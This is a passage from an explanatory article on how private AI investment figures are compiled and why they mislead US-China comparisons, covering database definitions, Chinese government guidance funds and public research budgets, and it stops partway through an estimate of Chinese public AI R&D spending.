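# Why private investment figures can mislead comparisons of national AI capability

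## What private AI investment figures count

Private investment in artificial intelligence is the money that AI companies raise outside the stock market from venture capital firms, private equity firms and similar backers. Commercial databases record these deals, and governments, journalists and analysts use the yearly totals to compare countries. The most widely quoted totals appear in the AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put private investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1.

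American AI models are not far ahead of Chinese ones, though many readers infer that they are because American companies have 23 times the money. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford's summary of the findings, writes that China appears to have "nearly erased any U.S. lead", with the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. Lee (2026), in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, compares the gaps in investment and performance and concludes that lower private investment need not mean a proportional lag in capability.

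Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. Investment is a flow of money. Capacity is what a country has to build AI with, such as chips, electricity and trained engineers. Capability is what the finished models can do. A dollar buys different amounts of capacity in different places because wages differ and because, as Lee points out, restrictions on advanced chips could leave Chinese companies with less computing power even if they matched American budgets. The capability a laboratory gets from its capacity depends on how efficiently it trains its models and how much it learns from other people's published work. A 23-fold difference in investment therefore does not determine how much the models differ in capability.

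Private investment figures count the money companies raise, not the money they spend, and companies may spend what they raise over several years. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in March 2025, but it spent $16.3 billion on computing power in all of that year, according to Epoch AI estimates reproduced by Stanford HAI.

### From a funding round to a data point

The AI Index takes its investment figures from Quid, a data analytics company. Quid sorts deals into four categories: private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, and public offerings. Stanford HAI calls their total "corporate investment", which came to $581.7 billion worldwide in 2025, including $344.7 billion of private investment. The label is misleading because it does not mean what companies spend on themselves.

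Examples from 2025 show what counts as private investment and what doesn't. The $2.3 billion that Anysphere, the maker of the coding assistant Cursor, raised from investors was private investment. OpenAI's $6.5 billion purchase of the hardware start-up IO was an acquisition, and the $1.5 billion that the data centre company CoreWeave raised on the stock market was a public offering. Google's $40 billion plan for data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas belongs in none of the four categories because the company is spending its own money on its own assets. Nor does OpenAI's $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, which is a purchase of services. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026) lists what even the wider corporate total omits: companies' internal research, their capital expenditure, public funding, and all activity within publicly traded firms. The total therefore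 excludes Alibaba's development of its Qwen models and Google's development of Gemini, since both companies are publicly traded.

According to the appendix of Stanford HAI's report, Quid starts with Capital IQ, a financial database, and fills the gaps from Crunchbase, which is stronger on young start-ups. It searches more than 8 million company profiles for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning" in business descriptions and websites. For the private investment figures, it keeps companies that have received over $1.5 million since 2013 (the appendix gives 2015 as the starting year). It can then filter them by head office location, and the recorded deals add up to a figure for each country and year. Quid also keeps adding companies to its database, as Our World in Data notes, so the total for a past year can rise from one edition of the report to the next.

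Deals without a disclosed amount add nothing to Stanford HAI's dollar figures. Quid recorded 5,505 private investment events worldwide in 2025, and 324 of them had no disclosed amount. Stanford HAI gives the average event as $66.5 million, and dividing the world total by that average gives about 5,180, the number of events with a known amount. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) publishes another series, built on Crunchbase. According to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), around 40 per cent of the amounts in that series are undisclosed, and CSET estimates them from comparable deals. CSET also excludes debt.

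Quid's definition of a private placement includes new debt as well as new shares, which may explain a large disagreement about the United States. The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) covers only venture capital and reports $258.7 billion worldwide, $86 billion less than Quid. Its figure for American firms is $194 billion, $92 billion below Quid's, while its Chinese total of $13.9 billion is slightly above Quid's. The American figures therefore account for the whole gap, and the OECD's ratio of American to Chinese investment is 14 to 1. Large private loans and private equity deals for data centre companies would produce this pattern, but the published totals are not detailed enough to confirm it.

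### Which companies count, and for which country

Quid's keyword search picks up companies in drug development, financial services, defence and the "internet of things" as well as model developers. The category that contains model developers received $143.2 billion of the $344.7 billion. PitchBook, an American database of private deals, is no stricter about what it counts as AI. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) puts Chinese AI venture capital at $11.0 billion for 2024, including $1.5 billion for AVATR, an electric car manufacturer. Its list of the largest Chinese AI listings includes the car company NIO and the recruitment platform Kanzhun.

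Narrower categories such as generative AI cause more problems. Quid finds generative AI companies by searching for "generative AI", "gen AI" and "generative artificial intelligence", and its worldwide total for 2025 is $170.9 billion. The OECD's total for the same year is $35.3 billion. OpenAI's round alone was $40 billion, so the OECD must have put at least part of it in another category. Quid's search can also miss Chinese laboratories. PitchBook describes DeepSeek as a developer of an open-source large language model, and a profile with that wording would not match Quid's search terms unless the company's website did.

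Quid assigns a deal to the country where the funded company has its head office, regardless of the investor's nationality. Stanford HAI's chapter summary nevertheless describes the United States as "committing 23 times more than China", which suggests that the money came from the United States. According to OECD data, firms in the United States received about 75 per cent of the world's AI venture capital in 2025, but investors there supplied only about 56 per cent, or $124 billion. At least $70 billion of the funding for American firms must therefore have come from investors abroad or from investors whose location the OECD could not identify.

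Google DeepMind is hard to assign to a country by head office. The laboratory is in London, but Alphabet, Google's Californian parent, owns and funds it. Since it raises no venture capital, its funding is not part of the $5.9 billion that the AI Index reports for the United Kingdom, or of the American figure. Most model rankings still credit its Gemini models to the United States. An analyst who compares those rankings with private investment therefore counts the output of a large British workforce but not the money that paid for it.

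Companies also move between countries. Chinese founders started Manus, which makes AI agents, in China. They moved its base to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then bought it. By October 2026, Manus was raising $500 million after splitting from Meta, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). The country credited with that sum depends on the address the database lists on the day of the search. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025) includes a similar general warning about the CSET series, which also assigns investment by head office.

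### One dataset, several ratios

Even someone who accepts all of Quid's choices can get very different answers from its data.

| Quid measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Private investment, 2024 (worked back from growth rates) | $109.9 billion | $9.4 billion | 12 to 1 |
| Private investment, 2013 to 2025 | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion | 5.7 to 1 |
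| Newly funded companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 12 to 1 |
| Newly funded companies, 2013 to 2025 | 8,909 | 1,766 | 5 to 1 |
| Generative AI investment, 2025 | $163.6 billion | $1.48 billion | about 110 to 1 |

The annual ratio of American to Chinese investment doubled between 2024 and 2025, because American investment grew by 160 per cent and Chinese investment by 32 per cent. By Lynch's account, American and Chinese models traded places at the top of the rankings several times in that period. This suggests that the American lead did not double with the ratio, as it would have if the ratio measured relative strength.

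The cumulative ratio is much lower because Chinese venture capital peaked early. In Tng and George's series, investment in Chinese AI fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $7.8 billion in 2023, then rose to $10.5 billion in 2025. The 13-year total is arguably the better guide to what China has built so far, since past rounds paid for companies and engineers that still exist. But it gives full weight to early investment in older kinds of AI. Before 2020, a meaningful share of the Chinese total went into social and platform software, which has since almost vanished from the deal records.

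Counting companies removes the effect of deal size, but it gives a start-up with $2 million the same weight as OpenAI. The generative AI ratio is probably the worst of these measures for comparing countries' leading models, although it seems the most relevant. It uses the narrowest keyword search and omits the Chinese technology groups that build models in-house.

Very large rounds account for only part of the 23 to 1 ratio. Only 28 of the 5,505 funding events in 2025 exceeded $1 billion. OpenAI's $40 billion round was 14 per cent of the American total and more than three times everything Quid found in China; without it the ratio falls to about 20 to 1. AI Info Trend's *What the 2025 State of AI Report Reveals About Funding, M&A* summarises a count by CB Insights, another deal database, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised a combined $86.3 billion in 2025. Subtracting that sum from Quid's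 American figure leaves some $200 billion, or a ratio of 16 to 1, though the result is rough because it mixes two databases. The American lead therefore also reflects broad start-up funding.

Investment has since become more concentrated. KPMG (2026) counted $330.9 billion of venture capital worldwide, across all sectors, in the first quarter of 2026, and one OpenAI round accounted for $122 billion of it. China's totals are small enough that one company can change them substantially. According to Peng, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, roughly equal to Quid's figure for the whole country in 2025.

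Whether companies raise money privately or on public markets also affects the comparison. In January 2026, the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax and the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX listed in Hong Kong within eight days, raising a combined $2.4 billion. PitchBook treats such listings as exits, which let early investors sell, and excludes them from its venture totals. Quid would put them under public offerings. A Chinese laboratory that lists early therefore drops out of the private figures, while an American one at the same stage may still be raising record sums privately.

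### How much Chinese financing the databases miss

Zero2IPO, a Beijing research firm, tracks Chinese venture capital and private equity. It counted more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in funding for AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2026, according to OODA Loop's *China's AI start-up funding triples to US$16b in first quarter* (2026). That is more than Quid's figure for all of 2025. Either Chinese funding had risen sharply or the two firms were counting different things, and we can use the figures to roughly separate these explanations.

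Zero2IPO's figure was 185 per cent higher than a year earlier. The first quarter of 2025 must therefore have come to about 39 billion yuan, or $5.7 billion at the same exchange rate. Quid's average quarter in 2025 was $3.1 billion. The Zero2IPO quarter of 2026 is 5.2 times as large as that average, and the multiple splits as follows:

5.2 ≈ 2.85 (growth over the year) × 1.8 (difference between the databases)

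On a multiplicative scale, growth accounts for a little under two thirds of the gap, and differences in definition and coverage account for the rest. This assumes that early 2025 was a typical quarter for Quid, which may be wrong, so the calculation needs checking against other periods.

One test uses figures for the nine months to September 2026. TMTPost's *前三季度中国股权投资市场投资超9300亿元，AI与机器人领域投资暴涨超200%* reports more than 400 billion yuan of investment in AI and robotics in China, up 212 per cent; 梁 (2026), in *头部创投机构展望2027年*, traces the figure to a speech by Zero2IPO's chairman. That growth rate implies about 128 billion yuan for the same months of 2025. At that pace, the 2025 total would be 171 billion yuan, or $25 billion, twice Quid's total. A second test uses PitchBook's figure for China from January to 12 April 2026, which Tng and George give as $9.1 billion. Zero2IPO's first-quarter total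 is 1.8 times that, for a slightly shorter period. PitchBook's figures for early 2026 are also about three times their 2025 pace, close to the growth that Zero2IPO found. So the boom was real, and Zero2IPO's count is 1.8 to 2 times the American ones.

Robotics explains some of the difference. ZERONE, a competing Chinese database, counts AI and robotics separately. Yicai's *前三季度万亿元资金涌入股权投资市场* (2026) reports ZERONE's figures for the same nine months of 2026 as 203.5 billion yuan for AI and 87.5 billion for robotics, which makes robotics 30 per cent of the combined total. Its share was probably smaller in 2025, because funding for "embodied AI" (robots and other machines that run on AI models) rose fivefold to nearly $14 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). If robotics made up between 25 and 30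 per cent of Zero2IPO's 2025 figure, removing it lowers the multiple from between 1.8 and 2 to between 1.3 and 1.5. The remaining gap presumably reflects Chinese deals that Capital IQ and Crunchbase don't record, and companies whose profiles lack the English keywords. Quid also includes some robotics companies, so removing them all from the Chinese count overcorrects a little.

No Chinese database's total should be treated as the true figure. ITjuzi, which tracks start-up funding, recorded over 300 billion yuan for AI in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). 北京商报's *第三季度创投市场量额齐升 单季投融资超4000亿元* (2026) reports that ITjuzi recorded another 112.6 billion yuan in the third quarter. The sum, more than 410 billion yuan, is twice ZERONE's AI figure for the same nine months. ITjuzi may have included robotics in its first-half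 figure, but ZERONE's total for AI and robotics combined is still only 291 billion yuan.

These corrections raise China's private investment in 2025 from $12.4 billion to between $16 billion and $25 billion. With Quid's American total unchanged, the ratio of American to Chinese investment falls from 23 to 1 to between 12 to 1 and 18 to 1. The 12 to 1 ratio understates the gap, because it adds Chinese robotics without widening the American definition to match. The 2026 boom did not obviously close the gap. Lee cites PitchBook figures that put first-quarter fundraising by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at about $172 billion, more than ten times Zero2IPO's total for all Chinese AI start-ups.

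Stanford HAI cautions that its private investment figures "do not account for government-backed funding in countries like China", and cites an estimate that government guidance funds, which Chinese authorities set up to finance favoured industries, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The caution is sound, but Quid's data separate private money from public less cleanly than it implies. The report's appendix lists governments among the investors whose stakes Quid records, so a state fund that joins an ordinary funding round can enter the database too. State funds often join such rounds in China. Tng and George count government-linked investors in more than 140 of just over 1,000 AI deals in 2025, and ITjuzi's data show state-backed investors in 1,789 of 3,566 deals across all sectors in the third quarter of 2026. Some of China's $12.4 billion is therefore probably state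 money already, and an analyst who adds the guidance funds to it will count that part twice.

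## How Chinese government guidance funds finance AI

A government guidance fund pools money from a central or local government in China with money from partners. It buys shares in companies, or stakes in other funds that do so, and aims to sell them later at a profit. By contrast, a government does not expect to get a subsidy back. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, by Wei, Ang and Jia, traces the official term to a 2005 decree and counts 1,849 funds by 2021. Governments created more than 400 of them in 2016.

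A change in budget rules helped cause that boom. KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, a survey of Chinese state investors, explains that from 2014 higher authorities could take back money that local governments had left idle for more than two years. Guidance funds gave local governments somewhere to put that money. Some local governments therefore probably set up funds to keep their budgets, without particular companies in mind.

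### From the state budget to a company

The agency behind a guidance fund announces a target size and pledges part of it from its budget, which comes from taxes and land sales. It then seeks the rest from investors. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Luong (2024) puts the government's share at 20 to 30 per cent of the target. Much of the remainder comes from state-owned companies and state banks, although Chinese officials call it "social capital", which suggests private money. In *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) cite the first national chip fund, in which the Ministry of Finance held 26 per cent, an arm of the China Development Bank 23 per cent and the state tobacco company 14 per cent. No private investor took part in its first phase.

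Guidance funds are usually limited partnerships, in which the investors (limited partners) supply the money and a manager (the general partner) chooses the companies. A guidance fund can also be a limited partner in other funds, so money from the state budget can pass through several funds before it reaches a start-up.

Kwan's *China's VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital* describes the three tiers of the national venture capital guidance fund of 2025. Central government money enters a national "mother fund", which invests in three regional funds covering Beijing and its surroundings, the Yangtze River Delta, and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong. The regional funds invest partly on their own and partly through sub-funds. Private venture capital firms typically run these sub-funds, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The sub-fund's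 manager chooses start-ups, buys shares in them, and sells the shares when a company lists on a stock exchange or finds a buyer. The proceeds return through the same tiers. To attract private partners, state investors often let them recover their principal and an agreed return first.

In practice, the managers are less private than this design implies. According to Kwan, state-owned managers controlled about 70 per cent of the money in Chinese venture capital and private equity funds at the end of 2025. One state-owned manager, Shenzhen Capital Group, grew out of a city government initiative in 1999 and has invested in more than 1,700 companies.

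Some government funds invest in AI companies directly. KrASIA describes a family of funds under the government of Haidian, the Beijing district where many technology companies have their offices. These funds bought shares in the model developer Zhipu, the robot maker Unitree and the chip designer Moore Threads. In February 2025 the district launched another fund, worth 10 billion yuan, with a state investment company as its only limited partner.

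Adding up the sizes of funds in a long chain can count the same money more than once, because each fund reports its own capital. The national venture fund has 100 billion yuan, and Wang gives the registered capital of its three regional funds as roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan each. The four total more than 200 billion yuan, but much of the regional money presumably comes from the national fund.

### What state investors ask for in return

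Local governments want their money to build industry at home. Kwan explains that when a local guidance fund invests in a sub-fund, it generally requires the manager to invest more than the guidance fund's contribution in local companies. For example, if the required multiple is 1.5 and a city contributes 100 million yuan, the manager must invest 150 million yuan locally. Other funds set a percentage. Luong and colleagues cite a 2017 review of more than 60 local funds, many of which required half of their money to stay local. A few years earlier, 70 per cent had been common. Wang describes conditions that also require start-ups to bring capital back to the local economy.

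These conditions change a fund manager's job. Jin Yuhang, who chairs a Sichuan firm that invests in AI and semiconductors, complained in Caixin's *Venture Capital in China flounders as state takes over (Part 1)* (2025), "I feel like I've turned into the Minister of Investment Promotion". The firm's limited partners used to come mostly from the private sector, but 90 per cent now represent state capital.

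Many investors also insist on a redemption clause, which lets them sell their shares back to the company, with interest, if it misses a listing deadline or a valuation or revenue target. Wang reports that more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture capital and private equity deals contain such a clause, and that in about two thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Kwan writes that state funds often have to enforce the clauses because it has become harder for companies to list in China or abroad. Under guidance from the Supreme People's Court, investors have six months to use the right after a company misses its target, which encourages them to act before rival investors do.

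Repayment clauses give some Chinese "equity" obligations closer to those of a loan, which matters in comparisons with the United States. A founder who may have to repay it personally has a reason to avoid risky research. Investment totals that do not subtract repayments also overstate how much money companies keep.

The clauses are hard to reconcile with the government's wish for "patient capital", its term for money that can wait many years for a return. National funds may run for 15 to 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move. Caixin's *Impatient State Investors Hamstring Drive for ‘Patient Capital’ to Lead Growth* (2024) reports that industry insiders make the same complaint.

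### Why state money came to dominate

Foreign investors built much of China's venture capital industry. The foreign share of capital raised in China's venture capital and private equity market fell from 91 per cent in 2006 to 2 per cent in 2025, according to Kwan, who uses Zero2IPO data. New Chinese rules on data and monopolies made internet companies less attractive, and tension between the Chinese and American governments made American pension funds and universities wary. In August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. Wang notes that many international firms pulled back before the order took effect in January 2025.

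Private Chinese investors could not replace them. Regulations issued in 2018 curbed the wealth management products that had been the largest domestic source of private money. In 2021 the authorities fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and began an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi that ended with its departure from the New York Stock Exchange. Investors could no longer count on a profitable American listing. By 2024 venture capital fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade, and Wang estimates that the state supplied 82 per cent of new limited-partner money that year.

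State commitments grew in absolute terms as well as in share. TMTPost's *China's Private Equity Market Sees Strategic Shift* reports ZERONE figures for the first quarter of 2025, when government limited partners committed 418.8 billion yuan, 113 per cent more than a year earlier. With state-owned companies included, the state supplied 93 per cent of all commitments. The third phase of the national chip fund committed 224 billion yuan. Without it, the state's share would still have been about 88 per cent.

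Sources agree that the state's share has risen but differ on how large it is. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, cites ZERONE data in which the share rose from just under 79 per cent in 2021 to more than 90 per cent in 2025. KrASIA quotes an investment bank that found a rise from 20 per cent in 2014 to 41 per cent in 2023 for funds that raise money in yuan. ZERONE's quarterly figures cover only institutional investors, which may explain part of the difference.

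These percentages describe money entering funds for every sector, so they don't measure the state's share of AI investment. They also include state companies and city investment firms as well as guidance funds. Start-ups raise money outside these funds too, for example from Tencent and Alibaba, which both own shares in Unitree.

### Tracing the money to AI companies

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the $184 billion estimate that Stanford HAI quotes. The paper takes lists of guidance funds and their deals from two Chinese databases, Zero2IPO and CVSource. Such databases tend to favour large and successful deals, so the paper adds data from Tianyancha, which holds official registration records for more than 80 million Chinese firms. These records name past and present shareholders, so matching them with the list of funds shows which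 companies and other funds each guidance fund had owned part of.

Because 73 per cent of the money went first into another fund, the researchers followed each stake through as many as four layers of ownership, stopping when they reached a firm that produced goods or services. This connected more than 90 per cent of the invested money to such firms. The dataset contains 1,863 guidance funds with total capital of $912 billion by the second quarter of 2023, along with 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 firms.

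A keyword search of firms' registered business descriptions identified 1.4 million AI firms across China. Guidance funds invested in 9,623 of them between 2000 and 2023, through more than 20,000 transactions worth $184 billion, or about $19 million per firm. AI received 23 per cent of the guidance funds' money and 21 per cent of private funds' money in the same data, so the state funds favoured AI only slightly more than private investors did.

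State funds backed firms with weaker records than private investors did. Beraja and colleagues measured a firm's record by the number of AI software products it had made before it first received investment. Firms with state backing had made about one more product than firms that received no venture capital, and firms with private backing had made about three more.

After the investment, output grew faster at state-backed firms than at privately backed ones. After the researchers adjusted for a firm's age and earlier output, state backing was associated with growth about 500 percentage points higher than that of unfunded firms, and private backing with growth about 380 points higher. The result depends partly on the starting point, since a firm with one product needs only five more to grow by 500 per cent, while a firm with three needs fifteen. Privately backed firms still had more products,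 with about 14 more than unfunded firms by 2023, compared with six more for state-backed firms. Product counts do not measure quality, and the comparison does not prove that the money caused the growth.

Of the 4,115 AI firms that had taken money from both state and private funds, about 71 per cent had received state investment first. The researchers interpret state investment as a signal to private investors that a firm suits government policy. Their best evidence is that private money was more likely to follow when a guidance fund had itself chosen the firm. A direct investment by a fund from the firm's home town raised the chance of later private money by 21 percentage points, compared with an indirect investment by a fund from elsewhere. The effect was larger for firms with little software to show.

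State money may well draw in private money, but other explanations are possible. State funds may pick firms that private investors would have found a year or two later, and Beraja and colleagues accept that political connections may play a part. The 71 per cent figure also leaves out firms that had attracted no private money by 2023. There were 5,508 of these, or 57 per cent of all the AI firms that guidance funds had backed.

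### How to read the $184 billion

The $184 billion covers 24 years, so comparing it with a single year of American investment, such as the $285.9 billion for 2025, would be a mistake. A simple annual average is also a poor guide to any one year, because the funds' AI investment has grown since 2015.

It also defines AI broadly, with keywords that include big data, image processing, data science, robotics and automation. A factory automation company with no machine learning products could match, and the whole investment in it would then count as AI. Quid's search terms are much narrower, so the $184 billion is not comparable with the $131.8 billion of Chinese private investment that Quid recorded between 2013 and 2025. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, mistakenly says that the money went to 1.4 million AI firms. That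 is the number of AI firms in the registry, and fewer than one in a hundred of them received any.

Only part of the $184 billion is government spending. If government budgets supplied 20 to 30 per cent of it, in line with Luong's figure for fund targets, they contributed $37 billion to $55 billion. However, Beraja and colleagues write that the government agency usually supplies the majority of a fund's capital. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though the difference matters less if the other partners are state companies and banks. An analyst can use most of the $184 billion to measure money under state direction, but needs a smaller number for fiscal cost.

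The largest doubt is whether the companies have received all of the money. Stanford HAI describes the $912 billion as money that the funds "deployed". The paper's introduction also says the funds invested it, but its data section calls the same sum "total capital", which is what the funds have to invest. Dividing $184 billion by AI's 23 per cent share gives about $800 billion of investment across all sectors. That would mean the funds had placed almost nine tenths of their capital in companies by 2023, which is hard to believe given other evidence on guidance funds.

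### Money promised and money spent

A guidance fund's target is the amount its sponsors hope to raise. Committed capital is what investors have promised, and paid-in capital is what they have transferred to the fund. Even paid-in capital can sit in the fund's account for years before the fund invests it in a company.

At the end of 2024, according to Zero2IPO figures cited by Wang, 2,023 funds had committed capital of 6.44 trillion yuan ($895 billion), or 62 per cent of their combined target of 10.39 trillion yuan. The gap has narrowed since early 2020, when the funds had raised only 43 per cent of their target, by Luong and colleagues' figures. Wang's main text gives a higher total of 7.7 trillion yuan because it includes public-private partnerships for infrastructure, which bring the number of funds to 2,178 but have little to do with AI.

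Zero2IPO measures commitments by each fund's registered capital, and no source gives a reliable total for what investors have paid in. The $895 billion is close to the $912 billion that Beraja and colleagues report for mid-2023, so their figure is probably committed capital too. If so, some of the $184 billion may be money that investors have promised but not paid in, especially where it passes through several funds.

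Wei and colleagues found that 26 per cent of funds had reached their target by 2021 and that only 34 per cent had made even one investment. The second figure probably exaggerates the problem, because small county funds count the same as national ones and Zero2IPO's records miss some deals that Tianyancha's shareholder lists would reveal. But even if the active third of funds held most of the money, it would be surprising if nine tenths of it had reached companies. The $184 billion is best treated as an upper estimate of what AI firms, broadly defined, received from guidance funds.

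Officials have reasons to announce more than they can raise. They can show loyalty to national priorities by setting a large target, but may be accused of losing state assets if an investment fails. A private equity executive told Wei and colleagues that governments in rich coastal provinces could mobilise up to 70 per cent of a fund's target, while some northern ones contributed no more than 10 per cent. One venture capitalist complains in KrASIA's survey that entrepreneurs "waste months trying to identify which cities actually have money."

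In 2016, Guiyang, the capital of the poor inland province of Guizhou, and a state-backed insurance investment fund set up a big data fund. They expected it to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan, but Wei and colleagues could find no investment by the fund as of 2021. Interest faded after the fund's champion, Chen Min'er, a rising politician who led the province, moved to Chongqing in July 2017. Guizhou also had few local businesses that needed big data services, and so few start-ups to invest in.

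### The newer national funds

Beraja and colleagues' data stop in 2023, before three large national funds that most accounts of Chinese AI policy now mention. The biggest is the third phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The first phase raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, and the second raised 204 billion in 2019. The third followed in 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), partly to expand production of AI chips and the machines that make them. The Big Fund supports the whole semiconductor industry, including memory chips and materials, so only part of this money is for AI.

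In January 2025 two ministries set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). The fund targets young companies across the AI supply chain, from computing power and data to robots and self-driving cars. Wang notes that some of its money comes from the Big Fund's third phase. Adding its 60 billion yuan to that phase's 344 billion counts the shared money twice.

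The 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) national venture capital guidance fund followed within a year. Its regional funds have signed more than 25 deals in chips, quantum technology, biotechnology, AI and other fields. Beijing hopes the fund will draw in a trillion yuan of regional and private money over its lifetime. Stanford HAI's timeline lists a "$138 billion state VC fund" for March 2025. This is almost certainly the same fund, listed at the total Beijing hopes for, which is about ten times the fund's actual size.

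Together the Big Fund's third phase and the venture fund hold 444 billion yuan, or about $62 billion, to invest in several industries over many years. American AI companies raised more than four times that sum from private investors in 2025 alone, so the national funds are far too small to close the gap in private funding. They matter most for chips, where the third phase is close in size to the $52.7 billion American CHIPS Act, although the Chinese fund buys shares and the American law pays for grants and tax credits.

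### Waste, herding and the electric vehicle precedent

How much capability China gets for this money is disputed. Luong and colleagues found funds that duplicated one another, managers with no investment experience, and money used for purposes unrelated to technology. Auditors in Shandong province found that nearly 2 billion yuan of guidance fund capital had gone into loans and financial products. Many regions set up AI funds although they had few AI companies, and some managers met their quotas with projects that barely qualified.

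Kwan argues that state money is badly suited to risk. State managers have a duty to preserve public assets, so they prefer established companies, and the need for approval from several agencies slows them down. The best private managers often don't need such a partner. SCCEI's *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* summarises a 2019 field experiment with Zero2IPO and concludes that state-linked investors may fail to attract the best firms. This suggests a less favourable explanation for the weaker firms in Beraja and colleagues' data. Guidance funds may find promising firms that others overlook, or they may get the ones that stronger investors did not want. The faster growth of state-backed firms supports the first explanation, but their lower output in 2023 is consistent with the second.

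The way Beijing sets priorities leads to herding. In November 2023 the industry ministry named humanoid robots as a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities soon published their own robot plans and created funds to support them, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market. A similar rush had produced at least 130 language models in China by the middle of 2023. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called it a waste of resources, especially computing power. Guidance funds don't fully explain that rush, since companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also joined it.

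Wang accepts most of these criticisms but still defends the system, arguing that the waste is unavoidable when building an industry quickly, as it was with electric vehicles. About 500 Chinese electric vehicle ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, and some 400 later closed. The survivors had learned to produce cheaply enough to compete anywhere, and in 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars, while Tesla sold 1.64 million. Investors lost money on most of the ventures, but the country gained suppliers, engineers and lower prices. Wang sees the same process in AI, where competition has cut the price of using Chinese models by more than 90 per cent.

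The precedent is weaker evidence for guidance funds than it first appears. Wang's own explanation for the boom is subsidies, tax breaks and easy production licences. The most famous state investment of the period was Hefei's 7 billion yuan rescue of the car company NIO in 2020, which brought NIO's Chinese headquarters and a large factory to the city. But Kwan points out that this was not venture capital, because a city investment company invested directly in a company already on the stock market. Yibin, a liquor and coal city in Sichuan, is a better example. It used a group of industrial funds to attract the battery maker CATL and its suppliers, and now makes one in seven of the world's vehicle batteries, according to KrASIA. These cases show that Chinese local governments can build an industry with equity investments, but not how often such attempts succeed. A count of those attempts would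 also have to include Guizhou's big data fund.

Cars and batteries were also established products when China set out to make them more cheaply. Kwan argues that state investors are good at catching up because they can see which technologies already work, but much worse at choosing between unproven ones. If Kwan is right, guidance funds should help China most in robots, chips and the application of existing models, and least in research on new kinds of model.

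Caixin's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 2)* (2025) reports that criticism of the funds' dominance prompted China's top policymakers to step in. In January 2025, Beijing issued guidelines telling local governments to stop creating funds merely to attract businesses, to review results over longer periods and to tolerate some failures. Shanghai had already merged two of its large state investors in 2024. If the guidelines work, a yuan of guidance fund money will buy more in the coming years than it did between 2000 and 2023, so the older record will be a poor basis for forecasts.

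## Public budgets, state banks and sovereign wealth funds

Guidance funds buy shares in companies. Governments also support AI by awarding research grants, buying products, cutting taxes, lending through state banks and building data centres through state-owned companies. Most of this support never enters a deal database, and government accounts often do not show how much of it goes to AI. Databases do record money from sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, but they count it as private investment in the country where the funded company has its head office.

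### Looking for AI in China's research budget

China's 2026 national budget for science and technology, covering all fields, is nearly 1.3 trillion yuan ($190 billion), according to *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026). The finance ministry divides its published accounts by type of work, such as basic or applied research, so they have no line for AI. Some of the money reaches AI researchers through grant competitions, and analysts can use the published project descriptions to count AI projects.

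Without official figures, people made some very high guesses about China's AI spending. A speaker at a US Air Force event forecast that it would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. Two CSET researchers, Acharya and Arnold (2019), tested such claims in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*. They started with the 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) that the ministry reported for civilian research and development in 2018, then used two grant programmes to estimate what share went to AI.

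For basic research they used the National Natural Science Foundation. A keyword search found AI in 3.1 per cent of its grant money, while the foundation's own statistics gave 1.2 per cent for AI alone and 3.2 per cent with automation. For applied research and development they read 40 funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs, which described 594 sub-projects. Only 22 mentioned AI, intelligent systems or methods such as neural networks, but 85 qualified once the researchers also accepted robotics, autonomy and "smart" systems. These counts translated into 3 to 13 per cent of the money. The researchers lowered the upper figure to 10 per cent because many of the robotics and "smart" projects would mainly develop hardware. The calculation was then:

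Basic research: 64.9 billion yuan × 1 to 3% ≈ 0.65 to 2 billion yuan

Applied research and development: 371.8 billion yuan × 3 to 10% ≈ 11 to 37 billion yuan

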